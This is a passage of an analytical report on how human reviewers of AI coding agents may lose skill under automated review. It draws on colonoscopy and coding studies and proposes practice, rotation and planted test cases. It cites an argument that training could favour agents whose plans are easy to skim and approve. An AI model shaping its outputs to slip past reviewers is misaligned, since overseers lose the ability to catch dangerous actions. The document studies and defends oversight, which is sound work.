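The closest evidence on checking comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how well doctors at four Polish centres did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a similar comparison in Norway but tested the doctors after taking the AI away.

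| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, after exposure to AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The 6-percentage-point drop in detection in the Polish study rests on 1,443 procedures done without AI, and the margin of error puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the study compared only the three months before with the three months after, without randomising doctors to either period. The season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the drop. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection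 fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. Chance would produce this pattern too, because a centre with an unusually good three months tends to return to its average.

If AI did cause the drop, simple loss of skill is a doubtful explanation. These experienced doctors were still doing hundreds of procedures without AI, and the meta-analyses suggest that a skill in regular use shouldn't fade that much in three months. Their attention may have changed instead, as they got used to waiting for the software to mark something.

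The Norwegian trial found no significant lasting change in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a detection after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting effect as large as the Polish one, though the two studies measured different things and a smaller effect remains possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors had not benefited from the AI while using it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

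Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at it kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring. But over three years doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

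The Polish doctors worked with AI on some patients and without it on others, much like reviewers who regularly hand checking to software and then take it back. The Norwegians resemble reviewers who have been working alone again for some time. If the harm is real but temporary, adaptive automation could keep reviewers in the situation where the harm is greatest.

### Learning to code with AI help

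Bainbridge worried that later generations would never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks in a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 0.74 standard deviations) and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. People without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from fixing them.

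Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Twelve participants left the code writing or the debugging to it, and their three patterns of use each averaged below 40 percent. Another twelve asked for explanations or only asked about concepts, and their patterns averaged 65 percent or more. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The quiz also came right after a session of at most 35 minutes, so the study shows that people learned less at first but not whether the gap lasted.

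Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program they have just made. In their experiment, 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group produced more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could inspect every change before accepting it and the agent summarised its work. Students who accepted changes automatically tended to understand less.

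The agent group did slightly better when everyone had to extend the program without the agent, but they also started with better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The students had not been told there would be questions, and a developer responsible for a real product would have more reason to study the code.

An employer can't easily see this kind of gap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that someone who uses AI in place of practice can produce the same work as someone who uses it to practise more. Testing people without AI is one way to tell the two apart. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data are much better at showing how people use their existing skills than whether they are forming new ones. It also cautions that the evidence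 doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

### What reviewers stop practising

A person who reviews agents has to work out what a command or code change does. They need to know the system it will affect, such as which database is live and which branch other people use. They also have to judge how bad the consequences could be and whether the user wanted them. Shen and Tamkin consider debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding important for overseeing AI-written code, and expect remembering syntax to matter less.

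Escalation reduces practice in all of these skills, though probably not equally. At the rates OpenAI gives for its automated reviewer, the 40 agents in the earlier example would send people about 30 requests in an eight-hour day. A full-time reviewer without such software could answer 672 in that time. The 30 are likely to be difficult, so the reviewer still gets practice in judging consequences, perhaps more per case than before.

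Reviewers' knowledge of the system is more at risk, because they pick up much of it from routine changes, which the software now approves without them. A reviewer who hasn't seen an ordinary deployment for months may not notice when something about a deployment is unusual.

Reviewers also stop practising how to spot a dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones, because escalated actions arrive already marked as doubtful. They would need that skill to audit the automated reviewer's approvals. Reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was right, so even the practice they do get lacks the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary. These are inferences from how escalation works, because none of the studies here followed reviewers' skills over time.

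### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Reliable oversight takes critical judgement, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what the agent is doing.
2. Extended use of automation weakens these abilities.
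3. Agents produce long, fast streams of output and keep asking for approval, so people fall back on quick habits.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve, which makes careful review rarer still.

Evidence from actual reviewers supports the third step more than the others. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts. But reviewers may take shortcuts from the first day because they aren't paying attention, so shortcuts don't show that anyone has lost a skill.

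The second step is less well supported. Much of the evidence for it comes from people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked an agent's work. The Polish study comes closest to testing this kind of checking, and the Norwegian trial suggests that any decline needn't last. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight made fewer errors, so active oversight might even preserve skill. It seems more accurate to say that passive oversight fails to maintain the overseer's skill. The fourth step is a reasonable warning, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop and give no measured case.

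They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people writing essays with AI. This is weak support, since we can infer little from it about whether the same people would miss a dangerous command.

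They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement, and that no screen design can remove the fatigue of a reviewer who has worked too long.

### Skills that may no longer matter

A harder objection is that some of these skills aren't worth keeping. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey, developers reported reviewing other developers' code less when they worked with AI. The survey suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, despite frequent claims that it is becoming more important. But people may still need a skill they use less often. The survey also found that people break problems into parts less often, but it acknowledges that nobody knows whether this skill matters for directing AI.

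Developers are also gaining abilities. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. About 37 percent described work they couldn't do before, and 12 percent described new kinds of work, such as building and directing agents. Choudhuri warns that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves people to judge it. The survey covered only gains, so it can't show whether developers lost skills.

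The objection is strong for clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more of them than people did, so a company gains little by training everyone to recognise a destructive shell command. Human skill is much more worth keeping where software does badly, as Claude Code's automated reviewer did with the vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote. A person deciding those cases needs to work out what the user meant and understand how the system works, so a company has most reason to preserve those skills.

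### Why better software can leave weaker reviewers

A company may let skills decline for sensible reasons. Gan and Gan show this with a model from signal detection theory, in which d′ measures how well someone separates errors from correct work:

d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the person and the software have independent evidence, their contributions add up as squares:

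d′² = basic evidence + human skill + software's contribution

Suppose people working alone detect 50 percent of errors with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Their sensitivity, d′, is 1.645, and d′² is 2.71. If training raises d′² by one, to 3.71, they detect about 61 percent of errors at the same false alarm rate. If software already adds 6.25 to d′², the same training raises detection only from 91 to 93 percent, and if the software adds 16, the gain is about a tenth of a percentage point. Further training therefore hardly seems worth paying for while the software works.

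In the researchers' simulation, an organisation chooses how much practice to fund by weighing its cost against the harm from errors. The software then fails after a long period of normal operation.

| Software | Errors detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected after ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
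| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best software had stopped routine practice altogether, although it bore the full consequences of every error. The percentages depend on invented settings, so only the pattern matters. The pattern depends on the assumption that human skill and software can replace each other. If better software made skilled people more useful, a company might train them more.

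Retraining after a failure takes time. If people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation needs to start with about 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³) to have enough until the training takes effect. Accepting more false alarms can also help. In the model, the organisation with the best software could raise detection at the moment of failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent by accepting a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5. For AI agents, refusing more actions or pausing the agents would often be cheaper than keeping a large reserve of trained reviewers.

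### Scheduled practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual, so some people may welcome the practice.

Regulators of other professions set minimums for recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

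A reviewer who works 520 hours a quarter would spend 11 percent of that time on seven 8-hour shifts of unaided review. At 84 requests an hour, the reviewer would handle about 4,700 requests in those shifts, which should be enough to stay familiar with the system. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous, only four or five of them would give practice in recognising danger.

During this practice, the automated reviewer could keep running, with its decision hidden until the person had made their own. The action would run only if both allowed it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the software's, so that it doesn't influence them. Disagreements would also give reviewers feedback, although somebody would have to find out whether the person or the software was right.

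Some evidence suggests that recent practice helps. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, which Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted the precision of a manual approach better than total experience did. But the Polish doctors kept working unaided on some of their patients and still found fewer growths. In the 1996 experiment, ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring, but this was an effect on attention, so it doesn't show that short sessions preserve skill.

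Companies would also have to record which reviewers practise. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. For reviewers of coding agents, that means writing and debugging code themselves, which is probably the best way to learn a system but is slower than using the agent. Half a day a month would take about 2 percent of a reviewer's time.

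### Rotation

A company can rotate people between reviewing and other work, or between reviewing with and without software. Rotation limits fatigue, and a reviewer who spends part of the month building the system will know it better. Rotation should help more with knowledge and attention than with detecting rare dangers, which reviewers get little chance to practise in either job.

Reviewers lose some time with each change of job. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If a reviewer needs half an hour to catch up after each change, one change a week would take a little over 1 percent of working time, and two a day about 12 percent. Weekly rotation therefore seems more practical than frequent switching, unless the aim is only to give people a rest.

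### Planted cases with feedback

Airport baggage screeners practice spotting rare dangers with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they caught the weapons. A review team could similarly plant dangerous requests among the real ones, block the planted requests from running, and explain each one as soon as the reviewer has answered.

Practice on work with deliberate errors gives reviewers the rare cases and the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-written code that contained deliberate bugs and reported that they had practised reading, tracing and repairing programs. Their reports don't show how much they improved, but the exercise is close to what a reviewer needs.

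A reviewer who sees many planted errors may think the agent is much worse than it is. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The explanation of each case should therefore say that it was planted. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests instead of real dangers, so the team needs to keep writing new tests. Cases where an agent has taken a vague request too far would be more useful than obvious deletions, which software already catches.

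The same cases can measure skill. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct items can distinguish people who detect about half the errors from people who detect 90 percent. It can't detect a small decline from one test to the next.

The table gives an estimate of the time a full programme would take one reviewer, assuming 30 seconds for each request and another 30 seconds of feedback for each planted one.

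| Measure | Hours per quarter | Share of 520 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 8-hour shifts of unaided review | 56 | 10.8% |
| Half a day a month of unaided coding | 12 | 2.3% |
| Weekly rotation, half an hour to catch up | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| One planted request for every 20 real ones during unaided review | 3.9 | 0.8% |
| One test of 200 cases | 1.7 | 0.3% |
| Total | 80 | 15.4% |

The unaided shifts still produce real reviews, so the time lost is closer to 24 hours, or about 5 percent. Planted cases and the test together take about 1 percent, so it makes sense to start with them. If reviewers do well on them, the company may not need the measures that take more time.

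Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss cases a break, a change of task or retraining. A reviewer who expects punishment for a miss has a reason to block anything that looks like a test, which would raise the false alarm rate and make the measurement less useful.
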